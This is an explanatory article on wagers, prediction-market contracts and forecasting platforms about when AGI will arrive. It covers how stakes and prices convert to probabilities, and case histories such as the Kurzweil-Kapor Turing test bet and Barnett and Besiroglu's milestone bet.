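# Bets and prediction markets on when strong AI will arrive

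## What people bet on when they bet on strong AI

Bets on strong AI are wagers, trades and scored forecasts about when artificial intelligence will match human abilities. Some people stake tens of thousands of dollars against a named opponent. Others trade contracts with strangers on an exchange, or submit probabilities to a website to be scored later. Researchers also answer surveys on the same question, but they stake nothing on their answers.

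In these bets, strong AI means AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, now more commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a different idea, the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. People can settle a bet about dates without resolving Searle's claim, because a machine could do an accountant's job whether or not it understood anything.

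Two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it counts as AGI, and then they cannot settle a bet on when AGI will arrive. So bettors choose a proxy milestone, a checkable event that stands in for strong AI. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, chose the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it cannot tell it from a person. Under *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), Kurzweil wins if a computer passes by 2029.

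A bet made in August 2026 depends on economic growth instead. Three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, bet against two others, including the economist Benjamin Moll. Their written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), never mention AGI. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached a year or more earlier.

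Either event could happen without strong AI. A program might fool judges in conversation and still be very bad at running a project for a month, and an economic boom with some other cause would still win MacAskill's side the money. Strong AI might also arrive in 2032 and GDP still grow slowly for years, because firms and regulators took their time. Anyone who quotes the odds on a proxy event as odds on AGI is assuming that the two would happen together.

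### Four sources of dates

The private wager is the oldest of the four. Two people or two small groups disagree in public and agree on terms. Each side stands to win the other's stake. In the growth bet, MacAskill risks $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. The parties set no money aside, and the terms describe the bet as an honor commitment backed by reputation. The winner may not keep the money. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice.

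Kurzweil and Kapor used a more formal arrangement, Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation runs. Their bet was for $20,000, according to Kevin Kelly's *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. Under the rules described in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), each side puts up the same amount, at least $200, and the winner names a charity, which receives both stakes and half of the investment income. A private wager produces a deadline and odds, meaning the ratio of one side's stake to the other's.

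An event contract is a bet that people can buy and sell. The Congressional Research Service describes the usual form in *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*: a trader who buys "Yes" may receive $1 if the event happens before the contract expires, and nothing if it does not. Kalshi and Polymarket are the best-known exchanges for these contracts. Most people can open an account, and they trade without knowing who is on the other side.

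The market price is between zero and a dollar, and people commonly read it as a probability. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these exchanges, points out in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that traders set the price by buying and selling, whereas a sports bookmaker typically sets its own odds.

The usual argument for trusting such a price is that traders can profit by correcting it when it is wrong. The *Prediction Market FAQ* on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that if a market did consistently worse than the best expert, anyone could make money by always betting on the expert's opinion, and their trades would pull the price towards it. That requires enough people who care about the question. The CFTC puts trading on its registered prediction markets in 2025 at over $25 billion, but very little of what people trade is about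 AI. A former chief technology officer of Metaculus, writing in Asterisk (2026), found that roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume came from sports. He counted dozens of AI markets on Kalshi and Polymarket together, with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which company would have the top model on a given date. He judged these markets too poor to help anyone make a decision.

Manifold works like an exchange, but users write the questions and trade with play money, so a trader who is wrong loses only standing on the site.

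Forecasting platforms involve no trading. On Metaculus, the largest one with questions about AGI, forecasters give a probability, or a spread of probabilities across possible dates, and can revise it as often as they like. The site scores each forecast once the answer is known. Forecasters earn points and a place in the rankings, and some tournaments also award prize money.

The grading rule matters because a bad one rewards exaggeration. Suppose the site simply awarded the probability that a forecaster had given to whatever happened. Someone who rightly believes a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six would then score better on average by saying 5%, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* shows. Metaculus instead uses a logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes far more than it rewards confident successes, so forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe.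 A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and says so gets 68 points if it happens and loses 132 if it does not, for an expected score of 28. Saying 90% would gain 85 points or lose 232, which lowers the expected score to 21.

The site publishes a "community prediction", which is a time-weighted median of all the forecasts. Forecasters who answer a question about the 2040s may wait twenty years for their points.

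In an expert survey, the organisers ask a list of people, typically researchers who have published at AI conferences, either for the probability of strong AI by a given year or for the year by which it reaches a given probability. They then report the median answer. Respondents aren't rewarded for being right or penalised for being wrong, and if the survey is anonymous, nobody can hold them to their answers later. But a survey reaches people who would never open an account on an exchange, and it can use a definition of AGI too loose for a bet, because nobody has to rule on who won.

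### Median dates and cumulative probability

Most of these numbers are points on the same kind of curve. A person's timeline is their probability distribution over the date when strong AI arrives. It is easiest to write down as cumulative probabilities, which are the chances that strong AI will have arrived by the end of particular years. These probabilities never fall as the deadline moves later. Here are two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic.

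| Strong AI by the end of | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 2% |
| 2032 | 30% | 15% |
| 2037 | 50% | 50% |
| 2050 | 70% | 95% |

The median date is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. For both Ana and Ben it is the end of 2037. Each thinks strong AI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2037. The chance a forecaster gives to a particular period is the chance of arrival by its end minus the chance of arrival before it starts. For the five years from 2033 to 2037, Ana's is 50% minus 30%, or 20%, and Ben's is 35%.

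Forecasters prefer the median to the average because strong AI might never arrive. If Ana gives that a 15% chance, she can't calculate an average date, because "never" has no date to include, but she can still have a median. Similarly, a group's median is the middle date when everyone's dates are ordered from earliest to latest.

Ana and Ben have the same median date but could still bet against each other. Ana gives strong AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and Ben gives it 15%, so some odds between those figures would look good to both. A headline reading "forecasters expect AGI in 2037" would hide this disagreement. A bet with a single deadline shows roughly where two people stand on that date, but not on others. An exchange or platform can get closer to the full probability curve by running the same question with a series of deadlines, as long as the rest of the wording stays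 the same.

### The case for betting

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, is the most persistent advocate of betting on beliefs. In *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016), a post on the economics site Econlib, he writes that he once thought only fools bet, but now thinks that "people who don't bet are knaves". Anyone who takes his Bettor's Oath promises to "bet on my words, refine them, or recant". Metaculus reprinted the oath when it opened a series of questions on his wagers.

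Part of the argument for betting is that it forces people to be precise. The claim "AI will transform the economy soon" cannot be proved wrong, because it names no date and no amount. To bet on it, someone has to supply both, and a way to check them. The growth wager is an example. Moll proposed it on X on 14 August 2026, and MacAskill replied with terms the same day. On 15 August Moll posted a clause to stop an ordinary rebound from a recession counting as a boom. MacAskill posted another specifying that "per capita" means per human being, even if official statistics one day count AI systems in the population. Drafting terms sometimes resolves the disagreement. Don Geddis, a reader commenting on Econlib, says that he and his friends often find, once they are precise enough to bet, that they had only misunderstood each other.

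A bet also makes being wrong cost money. The economist Alex Tabarrok calls it a tax on bullshit. According to a reference page on the forum LessWrong, someone offered a bet that looks profitable given their stated beliefs should generally either take it or change the beliefs. In *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan says that careless thinkers vastly outnumber careful ones, which makes the careful ones hard to find, and that a norm of betting would lead the careless to go quiet in public argument.

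Caplan says in *What a Bet Shows* that winning one bet may be luck, just as winning one tennis match is weak evidence of being the better player. A long record is stronger evidence, and at the time of writing he had won 14 bets out of 14.

### The case against

The standard objection is that the stakes are too small to mean anything. A reader of *The Silence of the Bets* doubted that $1,000 from a highly paid academic "really qualifies as being serious", when entrepreneurs stake everything they own on an idea. Small stakes can still make people careful if others are watching. One commenter on *Should you announce your bets publicly*, a LessWrong post, recalls a college poker game with a $1 buy-in in which people played carefully because a running ledger showed who was ahead.

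But betting in public can also distort the odds, which is the subject of the post. It describes a loan that the parties presented as a bet on AI timelines. One person lent another money for seven years at an effective 15% a year. The borrower thought there was a high chance that the world would end before repayment, or that AI-driven growth would make repayment easy. This makes little sense as a financial deal, because the borrower could have found a much cheaper loan elsewhere, and the lender was getting far more than the market rate, which is attractive on any view of AI. The author concludes that bettors in such cases want to show commitment to a cause or get attention, so the odds are a poor guide to what they believe. He recommends betting anonymously. The problem is probably worse for AI than for most subjects, because a bet that settles in 2033 brings publicity at once but money only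 seven years later.

A refusal to bet is also weak evidence of what someone believes. The economist Scott Sumner, writing on Econlib in December 2024, said he declines to bet because small sums would not change his life, strangers might not pay, and his wife would not enjoy seeing him lose thousands of dollars, not because he doubts his views. Before the US election that year, he gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning, compared with the 60 to 65% he recalls from betting markets, but he didn't bet, so his opinion had no effect on the price. The opinions of AI researchers who share his reluctance to open an account don't affect prices either.

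Tyler Cowen has a related worry, that an obligation to bet would become a "tax upon ideas". Caplan replies in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that people may think out loud without having to bet, and that the tax falls on those who won't back down after hearing good criticism. His reply seems fair, but it doesn't address Sumner's reasons.

The economics writer Noah Smith makes a more technical objection, quoted in the LessWrong link post *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, that a bet may be a hedge. A translator who thinks early AGI unlikely might still bet on it, because the winnings would arrive just as translation work disappeared. One could infer the translator's belief only by looking at everything they own and earn. Caplan responds in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that real people keep their money in mental compartments, and that when they bet on a question they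 consider that question. Tabarrok's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) says only that bets "usually" reveal beliefs. The philosopher Jean Baccelli's *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015) treats the general problem, of which strong AI is an extreme case, that money may be worth more to a person in some outcomes than in others.

Caplan is probably right about a $100 bet between colleagues. His argument is weaker for the growth wager, in which Andrew Ho stands to lose $200,000, because few people would treat that much money as separate from the rest of their finances. Raising the stakes addresses the complaint that they are trivial, but it also makes hedging more likely.

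None of these objections removes the gain in precision, which comes from writing the terms and would be there even if the stake were a dollar. The claim that bets identify the people worth listening to is weaker for strong AI. By Caplan's own account, that takes a record, and strong AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can win 14 bets out of 14 on it. Bettors can build a record on nearer questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, but no one has yet been able to check whether skill at those carries over to a date decades away.

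## How odds and prices turn into probabilities

Simple algebra converts the two stakes in a bet into a single probability, but the conversion depends on assumptions that often don't hold for bets on strong AI.

### The break-even probability

Suppose someone risks an amount a to win an amount b and believes her chance of winning is p. Her expected gain is pb − (1 − p)a, which is positive only if p is greater than a/(a + b). That fraction, her stake divided by the sum of both stakes, is her break-even probability.

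In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a LessWrong post, Nathan Helm-Burger offered Burja $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. Burja, an analyst of institutions, had said on a podcast that he would bet on AGI coming perhaps in the next 20 to 50 years, but not in the next five. Helm-Burger had left a job as a machine learning engineer to work on AI safety. He would be risking $1,000 to win $100, so his break-even probability is 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. If he thought AGI within five years was less likely than that, he should expect to lose money on average. Burja would be risking $100 to win $1,000, so he would break even if there was about a 9% chance that AGI would not arrive in time.

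Helm-Burger called these "10:1 odds", a phrase that people misread in two ways. The smaller probability is one in eleven, or 9.1%, not 10%. The implied probability of AGI also depends on which side puts up the ten dollars. A bookmaker offering 10:1 against AGI would pay ten dollars for every dollar staked on it, which implies a probability of about 9%. Helm-Burger was putting up the ten on AGI himself, which implies 91%.

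The offer doesn't establish that Helm-Burger believed 91%. He argued that language models would speed up human researchers and that machine learning had yet to absorb some important findings from neuroscience, but he gave no probability. He wrote that he couldn't afford an impressively large bet and was offering long odds to make it interesting. If Burja thought AGI within five years was unlikely, he should have been happy with even money, which would have been a far better deal for Helm-Burger. The generous odds seem to have been at least partly a way to get Burja's attention. The 91% also applies only to Helm-Burger's chosen test, a Metaculus question on the date of AGI, and one commenter complained that the post did not make the criteria clear.

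### Bounds from an accepted bet

Once someone accepts a bet, we can infer something about both bettors' probabilities from the same odds. Karnofsky's *Bet with Zvi about Omicron* describes his wager with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz on whether at least 75% of US COVID-19 cases between January 2022 and February 2023 would fall in the first two months. Mowshowitz risked $60 to win $40 that they would, so to expect a profit he needed to put the probability above 60%. Karnofsky risked $40 to win $60 that they wouldn't, so he needed to put it below 60%.

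The bet therefore implies that Mowshowitz's probability was above 60% and the other bettor's was below it. Mowshowitz might have been at 61% or at 99%. The 60% can't be read as their joint estimate, because if one was at 95% and the other at 55%, their average was 75%. The two also agreed to call the bet off if a new strain made the result unclear in a particular way, so strictly the 60% is a probability given that the bet stands.

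In the growth wager, MacAskill stakes $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, so the break-even probability is 10,000/50,000, or 20%. If both men expect to profit, MacAskill thinks the boom, as the bet defines it, has more than a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2033, and Moll thinks it has less.

Two people who have already stated their probabilities can choose odds that suit them both. If Ana gives strong AI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2032 and Ben gives it 15%, they could set the odds at the midpoint, 22.5%. Ana then stakes $225 and Ben stakes $775, and the winner takes the $1,000 pot. By their own estimates, Ana expects to collect $300 on average and Ben $850, so each expects to gain $75. Someone who saw only the stakes could infer that Ana's probability was above 22.5% and Ben's was below it.

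More offers would narrow the range. Someone who accepts a bet at a break-even probability of 20% but refuses the same bet at 30% probably puts the true probability somewhere in between, although people refuse bets for many reasons unrelated to the odds. All these bounds also depend on the loser paying up, and on a dollar being worth as much to the winner after strong AI arrives as it would be otherwise, which some bettors doubt.

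### Bid, ask and fees

For a contract that pays $1, the price in cents is the break-even probability in per cent. Someone who buys "Yes" at 48 cents risks 48 cents to win 52, so her break-even probability is 48%.

At any moment, a contract has two prices. The ask is the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell, and the bid is the highest at which anyone offers to buy. A trader who wants to deal immediately buys at the ask and sells at the bid. The gap between them, called the spread, compensates people who leave offers standing, since they risk trading with someone who knows more than they do. Exchanges want a small spread. Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program*, which began in March 2024, required participants to keep quoting prices, and one of its stated aims was a tighter spread.

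Many sites show a Yes price and a No price instead of a bid and an ask. One Yes and one No together always pay $1, so buying No at 57 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 43. Octagon AI, a research site, listed prices in early 2026 for Kalshi's contract "When will OpenAI achieve AGI?", which pays if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI. The last column of this table assumes a trader could have bought at both listed prices.

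| OpenAI announces AGI | Price of Yes | Price of No | Range for Yes, bid to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | $0.16 | $0.85 | 15–16% |
| Before 2028 | $0.28 | $0.73 | 27–28% |
| Before 2030 | $0.48 | $0.57 | 43–48% |

On the last row, buying Yes makes sense only for someone who puts the chance above 48%, and buying No only for someone who puts it below 43%. A person who thinks the chance is 45% has no reason to trade. Each pair of prices adds up to more than $1, as it should. If Yes and No together cost 95 cents, anyone could buy both and be certain to collect $1.

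Octagon AI gave the implied probability on that row as 48%, which is the ask. The midpoint would be 45.5%. Polymarket seems to use the midpoint. In late 2026, in Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, Yes cost 68.3 cents and No cost 37.3 cents for a valuation of $1.5 to $1.75 trillion. The bid for Yes was therefore 62.7 cents, and the site displayed the midpoint, 65.5%. A difference of two or three points between two sites may come entirely from whether they use the ask or the midpoint.

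Fees widen the range. Kalshi charges 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P) dollars per trade, rounded up to the next cent, where C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. It charges nothing at settlement. InGame, a site covering the betting industry, listed the same formula in September 2026. The fee is largest at a price of 50 cents, at 1.75 cents per contract. For 100 Yes contracts at 48 cents, the fee is $1.75, which raises the buyer's break-even probability from 48% to 49.75%. For 100 No contracts at 57 cents, the fee is $1.72, so the buyer profits on average only if the chance of an announcement is below about 41.3%. Octagon AI reported the price as 48%, but a trader who puts the chance anywhere between about 41% and 50% can't expect to profit from buying either contract.

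Rounding matters for very small trades. A single contract at 1 cent has a 1-cent fee, which doubles the break-even probability to 2%. InGame reported that Kalshi charges a quarter of the normal rate, 0.0175 instead of 0.07, on orders that wait for someone else to accept them. Fees also vary a lot between exchanges. In April 2026, Polymarket's *Trading Fee Schedule* for its US exchange set the fee for immediate trades at 0.10% of the money paid, which is under 5 cents on the same 100 Yes contracts, and gave a rebate of the same size to people whose orders had been waiting. By September, InGame was describing Polymarket's fees, like Kalshi's, as about three times higher at 50 cents than at 90, so that schedule may no longer apply.

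### Adding time

A contract on AGI by 2030 can tie up a buyer's money for years. If that money earns no interest, the buyer gives up what it could have earned elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 with probability p after T years is therefore worth p/(1 + r)^T today, where r is the annual discount rate. With p = 30%, r = 4% and T = 5, that is 0.30/1.217, or about 25 cents. A buyer who believes the probability is 30% and pays 30 cents overpays by about 5 cents.

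Four per cent is a realistic rate. The Federal Reserve raised its benchmark rate to a range of 3.75–4% in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *Prediction Markets Assign 30 Percent Probability to Bitcoin Crossing USD100,000 by Year-End* (2026), a press release about bitcoin. If the exchange pays interest on the stake, r is only the difference between that interest and what the trader could earn elsewhere. The formula also assumes payment at the deadline, but a Yes contract may pay sooner if the event happens early, which makes it worth slightly more.

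Buyers of No also have money tied up, so we can't just reverse the formula and read every 25-cent price on a five-year contract as 30%. At the same belief and the same rate, a No contract is worth 0.70/1.217, or about 58 cents. The Yes and No contracts are together worth 82 cents, but creating the pair costs a full dollar, so two people who both believe 30% won't trade with each other at any price. A trade at 30 cents requires a buyer of Yes who thinks the probability is above 36.5% and a buyer of No who thinks it is below about 15%. Locked-up capital does distort real prices on distant events, and the price could be too low or too high as a measure of what people think.

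None of this applies to a private bet, such as the growth wager, in which nobody puts money aside. Both possible payments fall on the same future date, so the discount shrinks them by the same proportion and the break-even probability is still a/(a + b).

### Reading a timeline from several deadlines

A series of contracts with the same wording and successive deadlines, often called a ladder, gives several points on the cumulative probability curve. Suppose that, after allowing for fees and interest, the prices imply a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, 35% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2030. The chance that AGI arrives in 2029 or 2030 is then 20%, and the chance that it arrives later or never is 45%.

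The median date, when the probability reaches 50%, falls between the last two deadlines. Linear interpolation is the usual way to estimate it, and assumes that the probability rises by the same amount every month. Here the probability rises 20 points in two years, from 35% to 55%, so the 15-point rise to 50% takes a year and a half. That puts the median in the middle of 2030.

The prices show only that the median falls in 2029 or 2030. If most of the 20 points belonged to early 2029, because a big release was due then, the median would be more than a year earlier. If instead the monthly chance of AGI arriving, given that it hasn't arrived yet, stayed constant over the two years, the median would move only slightly, to early June 2030.

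Errors in the prices matter more. If the last figure were 59% instead of 55%, the median would be the end of March 2030, and if it were 51%, the middle of November. The spread on the OpenAI contract for 2030 was 5 cents before fees, so the month in such a calculation is unreliable.

A ladder may also end before the probability reaches 50%, in which case it doesn't give a median date. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the OpenAI contract on a crypto wallet's site, showed 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030 on 3 April 2026. Because the last figure is below 50%, the median date for an announcement by OpenAI was after the end of 2029, if there was one at all. Naming a specific year would require guessing how the probability changes after the last deadline.

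### When the prices are out of order

A later deadline can't make an event less likely, but its market price is sometimes lower than the price for an earlier one. PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* gave Kalshi odds on 28 March 2026 of 51% for an official announcement before 1 April 2028 and 48% for one before 1 July 2028. Read as probabilities, these odds would imply a minus 3% chance of a first announcement in the three months between the deadlines, which is impossible.

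A trader could try to profit by buying Yes on the July deadline for 48 cents and No on the April deadline for 49 cents, at a total cost of 97 cents.

| First announcement | July Yes pays | April No pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 April 2028 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
| April to June 2028 | $1 | $1 | $2 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 |

She gets back at least a dollar whatever happens, and needs no opinion about AI. If enough people did the same, their purchases would raise the July price and lower the April price until the July price was at least as high as the April price.

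She would probably not make this trade. Kalshi's fee on the two purchases is about 3.5 cents, which brings the total cost to 100.5 cents, so the pair loses money in two of the three rows. Waiting orders would cut the fee to under a cent, but only one of the two might be filled. She would also typically wait about two years for a dollar that, at 4% interest, is worth 92 cents today. And the 51% and 48% may not have been prices anyone was offering. These obstacles can keep a 3-point gap open, but a 20-point gap would be worth trading on.

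Prices can rise with later deadlines, as they should, and still imply odd probabilities for individual years. On the same day, the chance was 56% before 2029, 57% before 2030 and 62% before 2031. That implies a 1% chance of arrival during 2029 and a 5% chance during 2030, a difference that is hard to explain with a theory of AI progress. More likely, few people were trading the later contracts and nobody had adjusted their prices to fit together.

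Similar checks work between different contracts. OpenAI is a company, so an announcement by any company must be at least as likely as one by OpenAI before the same date. The figures for announcements before 2030 are consistent with this, at 57% for any company and 44% for OpenAI, although they are from dates six days apart.

### Does the price equal the average belief?

Economists argued in the 2000s over whether a price of 30 cents means that the traders believe 30% on average.

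In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) examined traders who care only about their expected winnings. Each trader has a fixed budget, unrelated to her beliefs, and trades too little to affect the price. She puts her whole budget on Yes if the probability she gives Yes is even slightly above the price, and on No if it is slightly below.

In a simple example, ten traders have $100 each. Three give AGI by some deadline an 80% chance and seven give it 20%, so their average belief is 38%. The three put $300 on Yes and the seven put $700 on No. Each Yes contract needs a matching No contract, and the numbers match only at a Yes price of 30 cents, where $300 buys 1,000 Yes contracts and $700 buys 1,000 No contracts at 70 cents each. The price is 8 points below the average belief. If the three optimists become 99% sure, the average rises to about 44%, but the price stays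 at 30 cents because they have already bet all their money.

In this model the price equals the share of traders whose belief is above the price. Manski proved that for a price P the average belief can be anywhere between P² and 2P − P². At 30 cents, the range is 9% to 51%. At 5 cents it is about 0.3% to 9.8%, so the range is narrower in percentage points at very low prices. His example was a contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003. It traded at 75 cents in October 2002, which was compatible with an average belief anywhere from 56% to 94%. The price also contains no information about how much the traders disagree.

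Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* that few people stake everything they have on a tiny difference of opinion. They began with traders who have logarithmic utility, meaning that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the wealth. Such a trader bets in proportion to the gap between the price and her belief, so the bets balance when the price equals the average belief.

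If the same ten traders each have $100 in total wealth, the price becomes 38 cents. Each optimist now stakes about $68 and each pessimist about $47, so at that price the optimists together want about 535 Yes contracts and the pessimists want the same number of No contracts.

Richer traders still have more influence on the price. If the three optimists had $200 each, the price would be 48 cents, although the ten people's average belief would still be 38%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that this weighting may improve the forecast if people with a history of good judgement have become wealthier. That seems more plausible for football than for AGI, where a trader's wealth may come from owning shares in AI companies and have little to do with forecasting.

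Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a point of the average belief. For data on real beliefs, they used a free contest covering four seasons of American professional football, in which an average of 1,320 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning. Prices on a real-money exchange were generally close to the players' average estimate. Where they differed, the prices were further from 50 cents, which is what very cautious traders would produce and the opposite of what Manski's model tends to give. Wolfers and Zitzewitz conclude that Manski's special case is a worst case.

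Their argument is the stronger one for football. But they warn that the approximation may fail when prices are close to zero or a dollar, when beliefs are especially dispersed, or when something limits the amount of trading. Contracts on AGI have all of these problems to some degree. Those with the nearest deadlines often have low prices, few people trade, and some traders probably think AGI is almost here while others think it is decades away. The price of such a contract is a reasonable first guess at its traders' average belief, but it could easily be several points off even before accounting for fees and interest.

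The Marginal Revolution blog post *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) dismissed the whole question. It accepted that the price isn't the average belief, but questioned whether anyone had said it was. According to the post, defenders of these markets claim that the price is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best, and Manski hadn't offered a way of combining people's information that predicts better. This is a fair defense of election markets, which researchers can check against hundreds of results, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what traders currently think about AGI.

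For that purpose, Manski recommended asking people directly for their probabilities and, if they need an incentive, scoring their answers with a rule like the one Metaculus uses. But he wanted random samples of the people whose views were of interest, and Metaculus forecasters, like traders, choose whether to take part.

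## Private wagers on AI timelines: terms, proxies and results

Two people who bet privately have to write their own terms, whereas traders on an exchange accept wording that someone else has written. The bettors must also agree on the odds, a judge and how the loser will pay.

Even a simple proxy takes a lot of drafting. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the agreement between MacAskill's side and Moll's, specifies the official series for US GDP per person and allows for revisions to the figures. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third official estimate of that quarter, and revisions after settlement don't reopen the bet. The stakes rise with consumer prices. The weakest clause leaves the result to a neutral arbiter if the series disappears or the parties disagree, but they have put off choosing one. That is probably harmless for GDP, which leaves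 little to argue about, but a judge has much more to decide when a bet uses milestones closer to AI itself.

### The 2022 offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022, a LessWrong post gave AI a more than 30% chance of reaching extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years. It urged the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. They listed seven milestones and would win if no more than one happened by the deadline. One version ran to 1 January 2026 at even odds. The other ran to 1 January 2030 at 3:1 in their favour, so an opponent had to risk three dollars to win one.

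Matthew Barnett later went through the list and explained what was wrong with almost every item.

| Milestone | What the terms required | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | A score above 80% in every subject | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A very large training run | More than 10^30 arithmetic operations, or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices, to develop one model | Computing used in training had been doubling every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
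| MATH, a set of competition problems | A score above 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | More than 80% of the competition-level problems solved with a single answer that passes every test | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | A gold medal, on questions absent from the training data | A gold medal may be easier than he had been told |
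| A dishwashing robot | Washes, unloads and stacks dishes in under 120% of the time a person takes, with errors in fewer than 1% of tests | Probably still a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles, according to Tesla's own figures | Most drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. LessWrong user Tomás B. took the 2026 version, at $500 a side. Nathan Helm-Burger, who also made the offer to Burja, took the 2030 version and risked $1,500 to win $500, so he needed to believe the chance of two or more milestones being reached by 2030 was at least 75%.

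Several readers objected that these odds didn't contradict the post that had prompted the offer. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no obvious reason to take a bet that needs a 75% chance to be worthwhile. Barnett answered that the milestones were much easier than AGI, so a person who gave AGI 30% should give them far more. How much more depends on how much easier they are, which couldn't be determined from the terms of the bet. Barnett himself put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%. Offering it was still reasonable, because at 3:1 he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

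Another reader complained that a 33% return over eight years was worse than an index fund would pay, but the offer didn't require Helm-Burger to put down his $1,500 at the start.

### The concessions

The first evidence against Barnett's side came within months, when Google's Minerva model scored about 50% on MATH. He then downloaded the problems and read them. Until then he had relied on other people's descriptions and on the previous best score of 6.9%, which turned out to come from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model. He cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. Those are the break-even probabilities, so by his own estimate both bets now had an expected value of zero. Later that year, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he wrote that his views had changed substantially and that he had never meant to become known as "a long AI timelines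 guy".

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with an average of 86.4% on MMLU. This didn't settle the first milestone, which required more than 80% in each of the 57 subjects, but readers began to declare Barnett the loser. One pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, although the second milestone was about the cost of training a single model. Barnett conceded both bets on 16 March 2023 because he thought he would very probably lose and had little interest in winning on a technicality. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Both men paid, one of them almost three years before the earlier deadline.

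Nobody ever judged whether two milestones had been met, as the bet's terms required, so the concessions are evidence only of what the two men had come to expect. Traders on a play-money Manifold market, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, also expected them to lose, and in February 2025 gave them an 8% chance of winning the 2026 version as written. About three years after the offer, one reader counted all the benchmark and mathematics milestones as met, but not the robot and Tesla milestones.

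### Why the list was easy to beat

Barnett's retrospective treats the milestones one at a time, but his odds also suffered from the rule that he would lose if any two of the seven were met. If each had a 30% chance of being met by the deadline, independently of the others, he would lose about 67% of the time, even though each milestone was unlikely. One reader noted that progress on different tests tends to come together, which helps him. If the seven were always met together or not at all, he would lose only 30% of the time. The true probability is somewhere between the two. A bet on any two of seven milestones depends mostly on the easiest ones, so the dishwashing robot, which Barnett still thinks he was right about, could hardly affect the result.

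Some of the milestones were a little better than he later said. A candidate who knew 73% of the answers on MMLU and guessed the rest would score 80%, but as one reader replied to him, ordinary people score only about 35%. On MATH, a model that solved every routine problem would still have had to solve half of the harder ones to reach 90%. The training-run milestone seems worse because it measures spending, and a company could spend a billion dollars on a disappointing model. The Tesla milestone required Tesla to publish its own error rates, and a perfect record at Waymo, a rival, would not have counted.

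One reader argued that because the bet tested short timelines and Barnett had lost, he should now expect AGI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett refused to adopt those dates. His median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, and his median date for AI that radically transforms the human condition had moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected regulation, war or other setbacks to delay that transformation until long after AI scored that well on exams.

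He was mostly right about this. If AI had reached at most one milestone by 2026, that would have been good evidence against imminent AGI, since an AGI should manage most of the list. People with short timelines expected AI to reach two early, but that is also compatible with AGI in the 2040s, so it is only weak evidence for short timelines. It is stronger evidence against Barnett's expectations of how fast benchmark scores would rise. One commenter disputed even the first inference, thinking an AI might become dictator of every country on earth while still unable to wash dishes. Barnett concluded that "making a good timelines bet is really, really hard".

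### Kapor and Kurzweil's Turing test

Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil chose a single milestone and wrote a long procedure for checking it. Under *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Alan Turing's 1950 paper left open how long the test should last and how expert the judges should be. *A Wager on the Turing Test* calls for three judges, who each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each candidate. Each trial therefore includes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. The people try to seem as human as they can, and all four candidates may lie about their lives.

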